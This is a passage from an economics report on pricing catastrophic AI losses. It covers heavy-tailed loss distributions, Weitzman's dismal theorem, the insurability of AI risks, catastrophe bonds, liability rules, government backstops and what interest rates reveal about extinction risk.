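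Trout concludes that insurers are competent at pricing risks they know about, even with poor data, and fail when a risk has not occurred to them. His examples fit that distinction, but it is easier to draw in hindsight. Terrorists had already caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars before 2001, so insurers knew about the danger and underestimated only how large the losses could be. Similarly, insurers can already name many AI risks, such as a shared model failure or an AI-assisted attack, but they have no loss records from which to estimate whether such an event would cost $1 billion or $1 trillion.

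## Expected losses when the worst cases dominate

Most estimates of disaster costs start from the mean, either the expected loss from one event or the average annual loss over many. The mean works badly when losses have a heavy tail, because rare, huge events then make up much or all of it, and if the tail is heavy enough, the mean is infinite.

### The Pareto distribution

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution:

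P(loss > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss the model covers, and α (alpha) sets how quickly larger losses become rare. A lower α means a heavier tail. A loss ten times as large is a hundredth as likely if α is 2 and a tenth as likely if α is 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that losses from AI disasters follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum, m, of $1 billion. If α is 1, losses between $1 billion and $10 billion contribute $2.3 billion to the mean. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion are ten times as large but a tenth as common, so they contribute another $2.3 billion, as does every tenfold band above them, and the total grows without limit. If α is 1.5, each band contributes about a third as much as the one below it, and the mean is α × m ÷ (α − 1), or $3 billion. If α is 0.7, each band contributes twice as much as the one below it. The mean is infinite whenever α is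 1 or less.

Actual losses must stop somewhere, so an analyst can set a cap, C, and count anything larger as a loss of C. The mean is then

m × [1 + ((C ÷ m)^(1−α) − 1) ÷ (1 − α)]

or m × [1 + ln(C ÷ m)] if α is exactly 1.

| α | Mean with a $1 trillion cap | Mean with a $100 trillion cap | Mean with no cap | Chance that a disaster reaches $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $2.9 billion | $3.0 billion | $3 billion | 1 in 32,000 |
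| 1 | $7.9 billion | $12.5 billion | infinite | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.7 | $24 billion | $103 billion | infinite | 1 in 126 |

Raising the cap hardly changes the mean in the top row but multiplies it by more than four in the bottom row, even though only one disaster in 126 there reaches the lower cap. Nobody can observe the right cap. One hundred trillion dollars is roughly a year of world output, but a disaster that lowered output for decades could cost several times as much.

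### What past losses reveal

As with the five-event loss curve, a short record usually misses the largest losses, so its average is too low. A heavier tail makes the error larger. With an α of 0.7 and a cap of $100 trillion, a record of 50 disasters has a 67% chance of containing no loss above $1 trillion. Such records average about $16 billion per disaster, less than a sixth of the true mean. A few records contain a gigantic loss, which makes their average far too high. The errors cancel out over many records, but an analyst has only one. The problem is mild when α is 1.5. A record of 50 disasters then has an 87% chance of containing no loss above $50 billion, and such records average $2.6 billion per disaster, compared with a true mean of $3 billion.

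Estimates of α vary with the type of loss. The 1-in-100 and 1-in-250 losses on Verisk's worldwide curve for natural catastrophes imply an α of almost 4, which is partly because yearly totals combine many separate hazards. The three Lloyd's payment-system scenarios imply a much heavier tail. The worst attack costs 7.3 times as much as the mildest, and an attack at least that bad is about 1/33 as likely as one at least as bad as the mildest, which gives an α of about 1.8. But modellers chose these scenarios, so they are not evidence of how cyber losses behave.

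Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He measured each fall by how many times smaller output per person became, so a 50% fall counts as 2 and a 90% fall as 10. Falls of more than about 15% gave an α of 4.2, falls of more than 70% gave 2.4, and the 30 largest gave 2.3. The tail therefore seems to get heavier towards its end, but the evidence there is thin because the most extreme observations all come from Liberia.

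None of these figures is close to 1. For welfare, however, the critical value of α can be higher, because harm grows faster than the loss of consumption.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected welfare loss from a catastrophe can be infinite even if its causes have no heavy tail. He called this result the dismal theorem.

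Uncertainty about the scale of harm can make extreme losses much more likely. If the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and economists know its standard deviation, the chance of a fall of more than four standard deviations is 1 in 32,000. If there is a 10% chance that the true standard deviation is twice as large, the chance of a fall that big rises to about 1 in 430. Nearly all of that chance comes from the case in which economists have underestimated the standard deviation.

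Economists have to estimate the standard deviation from past data. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, explains that with n observations the bell curve becomes a Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Far from the centre, doubling the distance divides the probability of a more extreme value by about 2^(n−1), or 512 if there are ten observations, while the tail of a bell curve shrinks far faster.

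The next step is to value consumption. With the usual utility function and a relative risk aversion of 2, welfare is −1 divided by consumption, so it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The table combines the two steps, using illustrative figures of ten observations and a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level or lower. Each row doubles the distance from today's level on a logarithmic scale.

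| Consumption, as a share of today's | Chance of falling at least this far | Welfare loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 in 100 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 51,200 | 99 | 0.002 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 in 26 million | 9,999 | 0.0004 |
| 1/100 million | 1 in 13 billion | 100 million | 0.007 |
| 1/10 quadrillion | 1 in 7 trillion | 10 quadrillion | 1,500 |

The last column shrinks at first and then grows without limit, so the expected welfare loss is infinite. More data only delays the growth. Discounting does not make the loss finite either, because any positive fraction of infinity is infinite.

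Weitzman's formal result is about the expected value of one more unit of future consumption, which becomes infinite in the same way. Taken literally, it means that society should give up almost everything today to make the future slightly safer. The theorem needs three conditions:

- Economists learn the scale of possible harm from limited data, and nothing they know beforehand makes very large values unlikely enough.
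- Relative risk aversion stays above zero however poor people become. (For the expected welfare loss itself to be infinite, it must stay above 1.)
- Consumption has no floor.

The floor is the weakest of the three. In the table, the growth begins only when an American's consumption has fallen from $50,000 a year to a twentieth of a cent, so the infinity comes entirely from levels of consumption far too low for anyone to survive.

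### Does the theorem apply?

The climate economist Nordhaus argued that a heavy tail alone does not make the expected welfare loss infinite. In his simplified model, the factor by which consumption shrinks follows a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α. The welfare loss is proportional to that factor raised to the power η − 1, where η is relative risk aversion, so its mean is infinite only if η is at least 1 + α. If α is 3, η would have to be at least 4, which Nordhaus considers higher than people's usual risk aversion.

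Nordhaus's own α of 2.3 for the largest collapses lowers the threshold for η to 3.3, below the 3.5 that Barro and Ursúa needed to explain stock-market returns. He also uses 1 + α as the threshold for the value of an extra unit of consumption, but that threshold should be α, because his estimates of α describe cumulative probabilities. With an η of 2, however, all his estimates give a finite result.

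Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagree about the shape of the tail. Weitzman's distribution has a heavy tail in the logarithm of consumption, which is heavier than any Pareto tail in consumption, so no threshold for η protects against it. The historical record fits Nordhaus's milder tail, but it covers only countries with functioning neighbours to trade with and borrow from.

Nordhaus argues more convincingly that a government needs to know how much a policy would reduce the expected loss from a threat, whereas the theorem describes only the expected loss itself. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, their effect on the expected loss would be irrelevant to choosing an asteroid defence. Similarly, the value of a rule that makes AI outages rarer but does nothing about loss of control doesn't depend on how likely or severe loss of control is. This argument doesn't help to value rules meant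 to prevent the worst outcomes.

He also proposed a physical upper limit on warming of about 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman had already answered that such a limit would not cap the harm, because nobody knows how that much warming would affect human welfare.

### Putting a limit on harm

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts that a dollar becomes very valuable as people approach starvation, but not infinitely so. In his example, T degrees of warming reduce consumption to 1 ÷ (1 + T) of its normal level, so 10°C destroys 91% of it. He compares a thin-tailed distribution of warming with a heavy-tailed one (α = 4/3), each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. Relative risk aversion is 2. The value of an extra dollar rises as consumption falls, but stops rising at a chosen point. His formulas give these expected values, measured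 against a dollar today:

| Consumption level at which a dollar's value stops rising | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of normal | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 1% of normal | 13 | 63 |
| 0.1% of normal | 13 | 298 |
| No limit | 13 | infinite |

Pindyck is right that a limit removes the infinity. The first row also supports his more surprising claim that a thin tail can justify more spending on prevention than a heavy one, because the thin tail can put more probability on moderately bad outcomes. But with a heavy tail, the choice of limit changes the result 25-fold. Pindyck gives only a range for the limit, from a fraction of the value of a life to a multiple that allows for lost future generations.

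A more basic objection, made in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* (Arrow and Priebsch, 2014), is that infinite expected losses contradict the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose under uncertainty. If one policy leaves a 50% chance of an infinitely bad outcome and another leaves a one-in-a-billion chance, both have an infinite expected loss. The theory therefore cannot rank them, although anyone would prefer the second.

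In the St Petersburg paradox, a gambler tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds half a ducat to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, like the mean of a Pareto distribution with an α of 1. Yet the mathematician Gabriel Cramer observed in 1728 that no reasonable man would pay 20 ducats to play.

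To keep the axioms, economists must either rule out such heavy tails or use a utility function with upper and lower limits. Arrow and Priebsch develop the second option. Their argument is a convincing reason to reject infinite losses, but the axioms don't determine where the lower limit lies, and data on ordinary risks provide little evidence of how much worse extinction is than poverty.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) seems to offer a way to measure that limit, and Weitzman used it to make his model finite. Let λ be the VSL as a multiple of consumption, and q the chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. In his formulas, with a relative risk aversion of 2, the floor under consumption is 1 ÷ (1 + λ), and the share of consumption worth giving up to remove the risk is qλ ÷ (1 + qλ). The table uses q = 0.5%.

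| λ | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12.5% | 3% |
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

Weitzman values one person's life at roughly 100 times a year's consumption. The 7 is the average VSL divided by lifetime consumption, so changing the time unit from a year to a lifetime moves the answer from 33% to 3%. He thinks civilization could be worth far more per person than an individual life, and uses 1,000 as an example. He hopes at most to get such a number right to within a factor of ten, which in this table can be the difference between a third of consumption and most of it.

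### Weitzman's answer

In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) calls infinity a "side show". He agrees that society would not pay an infinite amount, and that economists can easily remove the infinity with a floor, a cap or a different utility function. But he argues that the resulting finite number depends on details that nobody can check. When Nordhaus objected that the usual utility function gives extreme results, Weitzman replied that Nordhaus used the same function in his own climate models, and that the objection therefore showed how fragile those models were.

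The calculations above support him on this point. Every reply produces a finite answer, but each answer can change several-fold or more depending on a limit that has little evidence behind it. His critics are right that the theorem doesn't justify a government spending everything it has, but it is still a reason to be wary of estimates that look precise.

Weitzman also argues that someone who can't decide between a thin and a heavy tail should lean towards the heavy one, as a homeowner with conflicting advice should lean towards buying fire insurance. In the Pareto example, suppose an analyst is 90% sure that α is 1.5 and gives a 10% chance to 0.7, with losses capped at $100 trillion. The mean is then $13 billion, more than four times what it would be if α were certain to be 1.5. But this reasoning has no clear stopping point, because an even heavier tail with an even smaller probability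 could raise the mean again.

### Applying the argument to AI

Both economists mentioned AI only in passing. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" with about half a dozen other possible global catastrophes, and Nordhaus named "robotic enslavement" alongside asteroids as an exotic event that justified attention to extreme risks. Neither estimated the probability of such an AI disaster or the loss it would cause.

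Weitzman suggested how to compare such threats. He worried most about climate change. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know a good deal about their orbits and past collisions. Genetically modified crops also worried him less, because natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes, which makes it unlikely that a crop bred for human purposes would overrun wild species. Advanced AI has neither a long record of disasters nor a comparable reason to expect limited harm, so by his criteria it is closer to climate change. He accepted that waiting to learn more would be sensible if the damage could be reversed quickly, which may be true of a faulty software update but not of losing control of an AI system.

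Economists who study extinction from AI avoid an infinite expected loss by giving death a finite cost. Because this cost caps the loss, the risk that Growiec and Prettner find acceptable depends heavily on the value they give to a year of life.

### How to report the result

An estimate of losses from AI disasters should always show how the mean changes with the cap on losses and the thickness of the tail. *A tale of tails*, a 2011 study, did something similar for climate change. It estimated the social cost of carbon dioxide, the harm done by emitting one more ton, with a model that allowed thin, intermediate and heavy tails for both warming and the damage it causes.

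Nordhaus illustrates a simple check with the question of how far from a geological fault people should be allowed to build. Planners work out a safe distance for the 1-in-100-year earthquake, then repeat the calculation for 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and so on. If the distance levels off, they have a usable answer, even if rare earthquakes account for much of it. If it keeps growing, any distance they choose depends on where they stopped. For the Pareto disasters, raising the cap from $1 trillion to $100 trillion increases the mean by 2% if α is 1.5 and by more than 300% if α is 0.7, so only the first mean is safe to use.

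A decision can be clear even if the mean loss is uncertain. A safety measure that costs $2 billion for each disaster it prevents is worthwhile for every capped mean in the Pareto table. One that costs $50 billion is worthwhile only if α is 0.7 and the cap is $100 trillion. Officials considering the second measure would need to judge whether AI disasters costing more than $1 trillion are plausible, and how quickly disasters become rarer at larger losses.

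## Whether insurers and markets can price the worst AI losses

If insurers sold cover against an AI catastrophe, the premium might seem to be a ready-made estimate of the risk from people with money at stake. But a premium has to pay for more than expected claims:

Premium = expected loss + expenses + (capital held × extra yearly return on it)

The extra return is what investors want above the interest on safe government bonds, because a disaster could wipe out their money.

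Suppose an insurer sells $100 billion of cover against an event with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year (an illustrative case, like the others in the table). The expected loss is $0.1 billion a year. To be sure of paying, the insurer needs $100 billion in reserve. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting up that money, the capital costs $8 billion, and the premium comes to about $8.1 billion before expenses. (It falls to $7.5 billion if the premium itself goes into the reserve.)

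| How the insurer funds $100 billion of cover | Expected loss | Cost of capital | Premium before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reserve, 1-in-1,000 event, 8% extra return | $0.1 billion | $8 billion | $8.1 billion |
| The same, but the event is twice as likely | $0.2 billion | $8 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 1-in-1,000 event, but investors accept 4% | $0.1 billion | $4 billion | $4.1 billion |
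| Ten unrelated 1-in-1,000 risks share one reserve | $0.1 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.9 billion |
| No reserve | $0.1 billion | none | $0.1 billion |

With a full reserve, the premium is 81 times the expected loss. Doubling the chance of disaster raises the premium by about 1%, while halving the return that investors want cuts it almost in half. The price of fully funded cover for a very rare event therefore mostly reflects the cost of capital. The price is a better guide to the risk when the event is more likely. If the chance were 1 in 10, the expected loss would be $10 billion, more than half of an $18 billion premium.

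Ordinary insurance is affordable because insurers can hold one reserve against many unrelated risks. If ten such risks each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a loss in a given year, the chance that at least two do so in the same year is only about 1 in 22,000. Insurers lose this saving when a shared AI failure could trigger all the claims at once, a problem known as accumulation risk.

Insurers could also offer cheap cover by holding no reserve for the event, but their promise to pay would be worth little. Regulators' capital tests, which are set at 1-in-100 or 1-in-200 losses, would not necessarily stop them.

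### Which AI losses insurers can cover

In 1982 the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner proposed tests for whether insurers can cover a risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses them to six and applies them to particular AI risks.

| Test | False answers from AI | Staff using AI without approval | Failure of a widely shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | met | unclear | met |
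| Insurers can estimate how often losses occur and what they cost | met | unclear | unclear |
| One customer's loss is independent of another's | met | met | failed |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | met | unclear | failed |
| A workable premium is affordable | met | unclear | failed |
| Losses do not come from the customer's deliberate acts or carelessness | met | failed | met |

The good ratings for false answers apply only if errors affect one customer at a time. If a new version of a model gave thousands of firms the same wrong answer, their losses would belong in the last column. Policy limits cap each claim but not the total, so 10,000 policies with limits of $25 million each could still add up to $250 billion (the number of policies is illustrative).

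The three failures in the last column are also connected. Because the policies can all produce claims at once, the insurer needs a reserve large enough to pay them all, and the cost of that reserve makes the premium unaffordable.

In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied Berliner's original tests to generative AI for the Geneva Association, an insurers' research body. They found that the hardest tests to meet were those on the largest possible loss, the average size of a loss, and information that customers have but insurers lack. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports the same assessment but lists the frequency of losses instead of their average size.

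CSIS considers the lack of information the most fundamental problem. Insurers can't see which models their customers run, or whether the safeguards customers describe exist. CSIS is probably right about routine claims, where audits could supply much of the missing information. Its view is less convincing for catastrophes, because an insurer who knew the chance of one was exactly 1 in 1,000 would still need the $100 billion reserve.

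Demand for routine cover is strong. Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in the six largest insurance markets. More than 90% saw a need for AI cover, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it. Companies that had already suffered serious AI failures were especially interested. This should worry insurers, because the most eager customers may also be the most likely to claim. The survey is poor evidence that anyone would pay a premium made up almost entirely of capital costs.

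Insurance can't cover extinction because it relies on people who escape a disaster to pay those who don't, and extinction would leave no survivors. This condition is more basic than any on Berliner's list.

### How much cover exists

Trout and colleagues expect AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers but not exceed what they can pay. They consider larger disasters, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, almost uninsurable without government involvement. They put the direct health losses from COVID-19 in the United States at more than $10 trillion, of which $30 billion of cover would have paid less than 0.3%.

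Insurers do have more money than this. Verisk estimates that natural disasters would cost them $477 billion in a 1-in-100 year. But they have already committed much of their capital to such disasters, for which they have decades of data. Their limit for AI depends on how much they are willing to risk on losses they can't yet model.

The policies on sale are far smaller. Leung and colleagues list limits of $25 million at Armilla, a specialist in AI cover, and $50 million at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works. CSIS gives the same range for the highest limits on the market. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate on data, standards and testing.

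AI developers can't buy enough insurance even for lawsuits. Semafor reported that OpenAI had as much as $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though accounts of the figure differed. Sellers (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case.

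Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, became public on October 26. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages concern risks to the business, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Anthropic warns investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any one insurer, and perhaps all insurers together, could afford to cover. It also warns that insurers may lack the expertise to cover such harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

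Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the passage is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely. But its point about capacity is consistent with Trout and colleagues' estimate and with the cover Anthropic has been able to buy.

### Exclusions

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers applied for AI exclusions in 2026. CSIS also cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. Insurers with approval can still choose to cover AI, so some of their customers may not lose cover.

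Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken a visible position on 461 of the combinations. They advertised cover in 53% of these, excluded the threat in 20%, and left the answer unclear in the rest. These figures probably overstate the protection because they come from public descriptions, not contracts. No product covered the combined losses that one shared model could cause across many insurers' policies.

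Existing insurance also matches recorded incidents poorly. Seven products cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but the same team found no cases caused by it in a companion study of 3,054 incidents. Only three products cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

In October, John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that for many existing risks it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. For example, if a warehouse burned down because an AI agent ignored a smoke alarm, a broad AI exclusion might let the insurer refuse the owner's fire insurance claim.

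Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover available. The objection is still a good one, and it gets stronger as AI spreads through ordinary business. Doyle also said there had been very few claims, which gives insurers little evidence for deciding what to exclude.

Ordinary insurance policies provide almost no information about the price of AI risk. Some cover AI without mentioning it, so their premiums include no identifiable charge for the risk. Others exclude AI, so they set no price for it.

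### The retreat after 2001

When insurers withdraw suddenly, they can add to the damage. Within days of the September 11 attacks, insurers gave airlines a week's notice that they would sharply reduce liability cover for war and terrorism. By early 2002, regulators in 45 states had allowed insurers to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Trout and colleagues describe how major construction projects halted because bank loans required cover that borrowers could no longer buy. Aviation was also disrupted until the federal government intervened.

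They fear that insurers, customers and investors could all pull back at once after an AI disaster, on a larger scale than in 2001. They argue that direct damage of about $100 billion could then remove several trillion dollars from US GDP over five years. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence from the 2001 attacks doesn't support a loss that large relative to the damage. Estimates of the GDP lost after those attacks run from about one to three times the value of the destroyed property and lost earnings, while this scenario implies a multiple of 20 or more.

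One difference is that insurers are excluding AI before any catastrophe. This gives lenders and customers time to adjust, so the shock after a catastrophe could be smaller, although more victims would go uncompensated. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude the catastrophic AI risks they now cover by accident, partly to warn everyone else. They want insurers to do more than exclude these risks, and they discuss several ways to provide the missing cover.

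### Compulsory insurance and a developers' mutual

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout considers requiring AI developers to buy insurance against catastrophes. A developer with $50 billion of assets that causes $1 trillion of harm (illustrative figures) can pay for only 5% of it, so it has too little reason to prevent harm beyond that. An insurer could charge for the risk in advance, inspect the developer's safeguards and refuse to cover reckless projects.

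Insurance can also make policyholders less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. It reduces harm only if the insurer's controls outweigh that effect. Trout thinks this is most likely for catastrophes that hurt bystanders, since customers already avoid products that hurt them. He would limit the insurance requirement to catastrophic risks and would not let a developer meet it through an insurer it wholly owns, which would amount to insuring itself.

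Critics point to insurers who set prices too low to win customers, or who encouraged customers to comply only superficially and hide evidence of negligence. Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent because, as CSIS notes, it took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security. Requiring developers to buy insurance could also create a lobby for keeping the requirement and give lawmakers an excuse not to regulate developers directly.

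Insurers' limited capacity is the hardest objection to answer. A requirement to buy $1 trillion of cover would amount to a ban, because nobody could sell that much. A requirement of $50 billion might be feasible, but the premium would reflect almost none of the loss from a $10 trillion disaster. If such a disaster had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, society's expected loss would be $10 billion a year, while the insurer's would be $50 million, or 0.5% of that.

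Trout and colleagues suggest that developers form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. American nuclear plants have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Members understand the technology and have good reason to inspect one another, because they share the cost of an accident. They could also jointly fund safety research that no single company would pay for.

The most useful information from a mutual would be the differences between members' premiums. If one developer paid twice as much as another for the same cover, outsiders would learn how the industry rated that developer's safety. But members are competitors and might argue over ratings for commercial reasons.

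A mutual of AI developers would have few members, all with similar technology. Suppose five of them each pledged $10 billion (again illustrative). One disaster could bring a claim for the entire $50 billion just as customers and investors deserted all five. Nuclear plants share this weakness to some extent, since an accident at one can turn the public against the others, but the other plants can usually keep selling electricity.

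### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers can also pass a risk to investors by issuing catastrophe bonds. The investors' money goes into a separate fund and earns more than the safe rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays the insurer and the investors lose some or all of their money. This cover is fully funded, like that in the earlier example, and it is expensive for the same reason. Trout and colleagues estimate that these bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

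Some researchers hope that trading in AI catastrophe bonds would reveal what investors believe about the risk, but the price level would be ambiguous. If a bond paid 8 percentage points above the safe rate, investors might expect to lose 0.1% a year and demand a large extra return for uncertainty, or expect to lose 4% a year and demand a smaller one.

Outsiders would learn more by comparing developers' bonds. If two developers' bonds had identical terms and one paid an extra percentage point of interest, investors would probably think that developer's chance of disaster was higher by as much as one percentage point, because the cost of capital would be about the same for both bonds and would largely cancel out of the difference.

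Issuers of catastrophe bonds for AI would first need a trigger that investors could observe. Wind speed works reasonably well for hurricanes, but the withdrawal of a model would be a poor trigger for AI losses, because a developer can withdraw a faulty model that has harmed nobody, and a harmful model may stay in use. Leung and colleagues found no accepted trigger for AI. Investors would also need costly technical assessments before they could price the bonds, since developers know far more about their own systems than investors do.

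### Punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who also contributed to the report by Trout and colleagues, wants courts to make developers pay for uninsurable risks. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that when an accident is small enough for a court to remedy, but the same conduct could have caused a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for that risk.

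Suppose releasing a system brings a 1% chance of an accident that costs $100 million and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion (illustrative figures). The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million. Since the developer would pay only after the smaller accident, the punitive damages would have to be

$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

for the developer to face the full expected cost when it decides whether to release the system.

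Weil's proposal has the advantage of working before a catastrophe, while the developer can still be sued. It also gives developers a reason to reduce risks that no insurer will cover. But the award in this example is 100 times the compensation for the accident, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. A developer might also be unable to pay $10 billion, so Weil would combine the rule with compulsory insurance. Some catastrophes may also come without a smaller accident first.

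A court, rather than a market, would set the damages. It would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe and put a dollar value on the harm, with all the difficulties of valuing a statistical life when millions could die. If the court thought the chance was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the damages would be $100 billion.

### Government backstops

Governments can cover huge losses without keeping a reserve, because they can borrow after a disaster. The United States has done this in different ways for nuclear accidents and terrorism.

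Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear plants buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all American reactors contribute afterward, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about any larger loss. Only the private insurance, about 3% of the total, has a market price. Collecting the rest after an accident avoids the cost of holding a reserve, but it relies on the owners of more than 90 reactors staying solvent. A similar scheme for the most advanced AI would rely on the handful of companies that build it.

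Insurers withdrew from terrorism cover after the September 11 attacks. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 ended that retreat by requiring them to offer it and having the government share large losses. Once total losses pass a threshold, each insurer pays claims up to 20% of its yearly premiums for the types of insurance involved, plus 20% of anything above that. The government pays the other 80%, and the scheme covers losses up to $100 billion a year. For example, a hypothetical insurer with $5 billion of such premiums and $11 billion of claims would pay the first $1 billion and 20% of the remaining $10 billion, for a total of $3 billion. The government would pay the other $8 billion, so the insurer's prices need to reflect only the $3 billion.

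The government charges nothing in advance for this, though it can recover some of the money from policyholders later. The scheme therefore makes insurance affordable by leaving most of the largest losses out of the price. A government could charge for an AI backstop. If it charged only the expected loss, the $100 billion of cover in the first example would cost $0.1 billion a year. That price would show officials' estimate of the risk, without the capital costs that make up most of a private premium.

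CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop modeled on the nuclear one and introduce it in stages. Leung and colleagues expect a backstop to be the last remedy adopted, because no AI disaster has yet forced politicians to act. They also think it carries the greatest risk of encouraging carelessness, so insurers and developers would need to bear a substantial share of the losses.

### Whether other markets price extinction

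Share prices leave out most of the harm a company might cause, because shareholders can lose only what they invested. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage and going bankrupt. The expected loss is $5 billion for its shareholders and $100 billion for society.

The risk of extinction would affect the share price even less. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That risk would give an investor who agreed with him no reason to prefer another company's shares to Anthropic's, because extinction would make all shares worthless.

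Traders also cannot create a contract that prices extinction directly. A promise to pay $1 million if humanity dies out is worthless to the buyer, who would not be there to collect. Sellers would accept almost any price, so the contract would trade near zero whatever people believed about the risk. A contract that pays if humanity survives doesn't help, because an ordinary government bond already does that.

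People can still bet on extinction if the person who expects it receives the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. The bet is a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Because such bets are loans, interest rates are the natural place to look for information about extinction, if markets contain any.

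The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish make this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to make them much richer. In both cases, borrowers must offer higher interest to attract savings. In the standard model, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

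r = ρ + δ + η × g

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, η is relative risk aversion and g is the growth of consumption per person. If ρ is 1%, η is 1, g is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, r is 3%. Growth of 10% would raise it to 11%, and a 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 8% (all illustrative).

When the three first published the argument in early 2023, 30-year American inflation-linked bonds paid only about 1.5% above inflation. They concluded that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy or destroy humanity soon. They also found that long-term rates tend to be higher in countries where forecasters expect faster growth. The evidence on extinction is thinner and comes partly from old surveys in which people who feared nuclear war saved less.

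Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that traders who expect the end of the world could profit before it happens, as other investors came to agree, even though they couldn't profit afterwards. If the rate on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity rises from 2% to 3%, the bond's price falls by about 25%, and a trader who had bet against it could spend the gain. But other investors would have to change their minds in time, and few funds can hold a losing position for years until that happens.

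Fear of AI could also push interest rates down. Workers who expect to lose their jobs may save more, even if the economy grows quickly. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term American rates typically fell after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Investors may have concluded that extreme outcomes were less likely, or they may have wanted to save more. Even a sharp rise would be ambiguous, since the model predicts one whether investors expect great prosperity or extinction.

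Interest rates are also too volatile to reveal moderate risks. A 10% chance of extinction over 20 years is about 0.5% a year, which would raise rates by half a percentage point. Between the end of 2021 and the end of 2023, the rate on 30-year inflation-linked bonds rose by more than two points while the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation.

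## The same disasters measured in three ways

Five illustrative disasters in the United States show how much the three measures can differ. The country had 341.8 million people in July 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026). Its economy produces about $33 trillion a year and grew at an annual rate of 6.2%, not adjusted for inflation, in the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

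The other assumptions are illustrative:

- The discount rate is 3 percentage points above the growth rate of output, so losing a given share of output counts for about 3% less with each year of delay.
- Each death counts as $14.2 million, whatever the victim's age or income.
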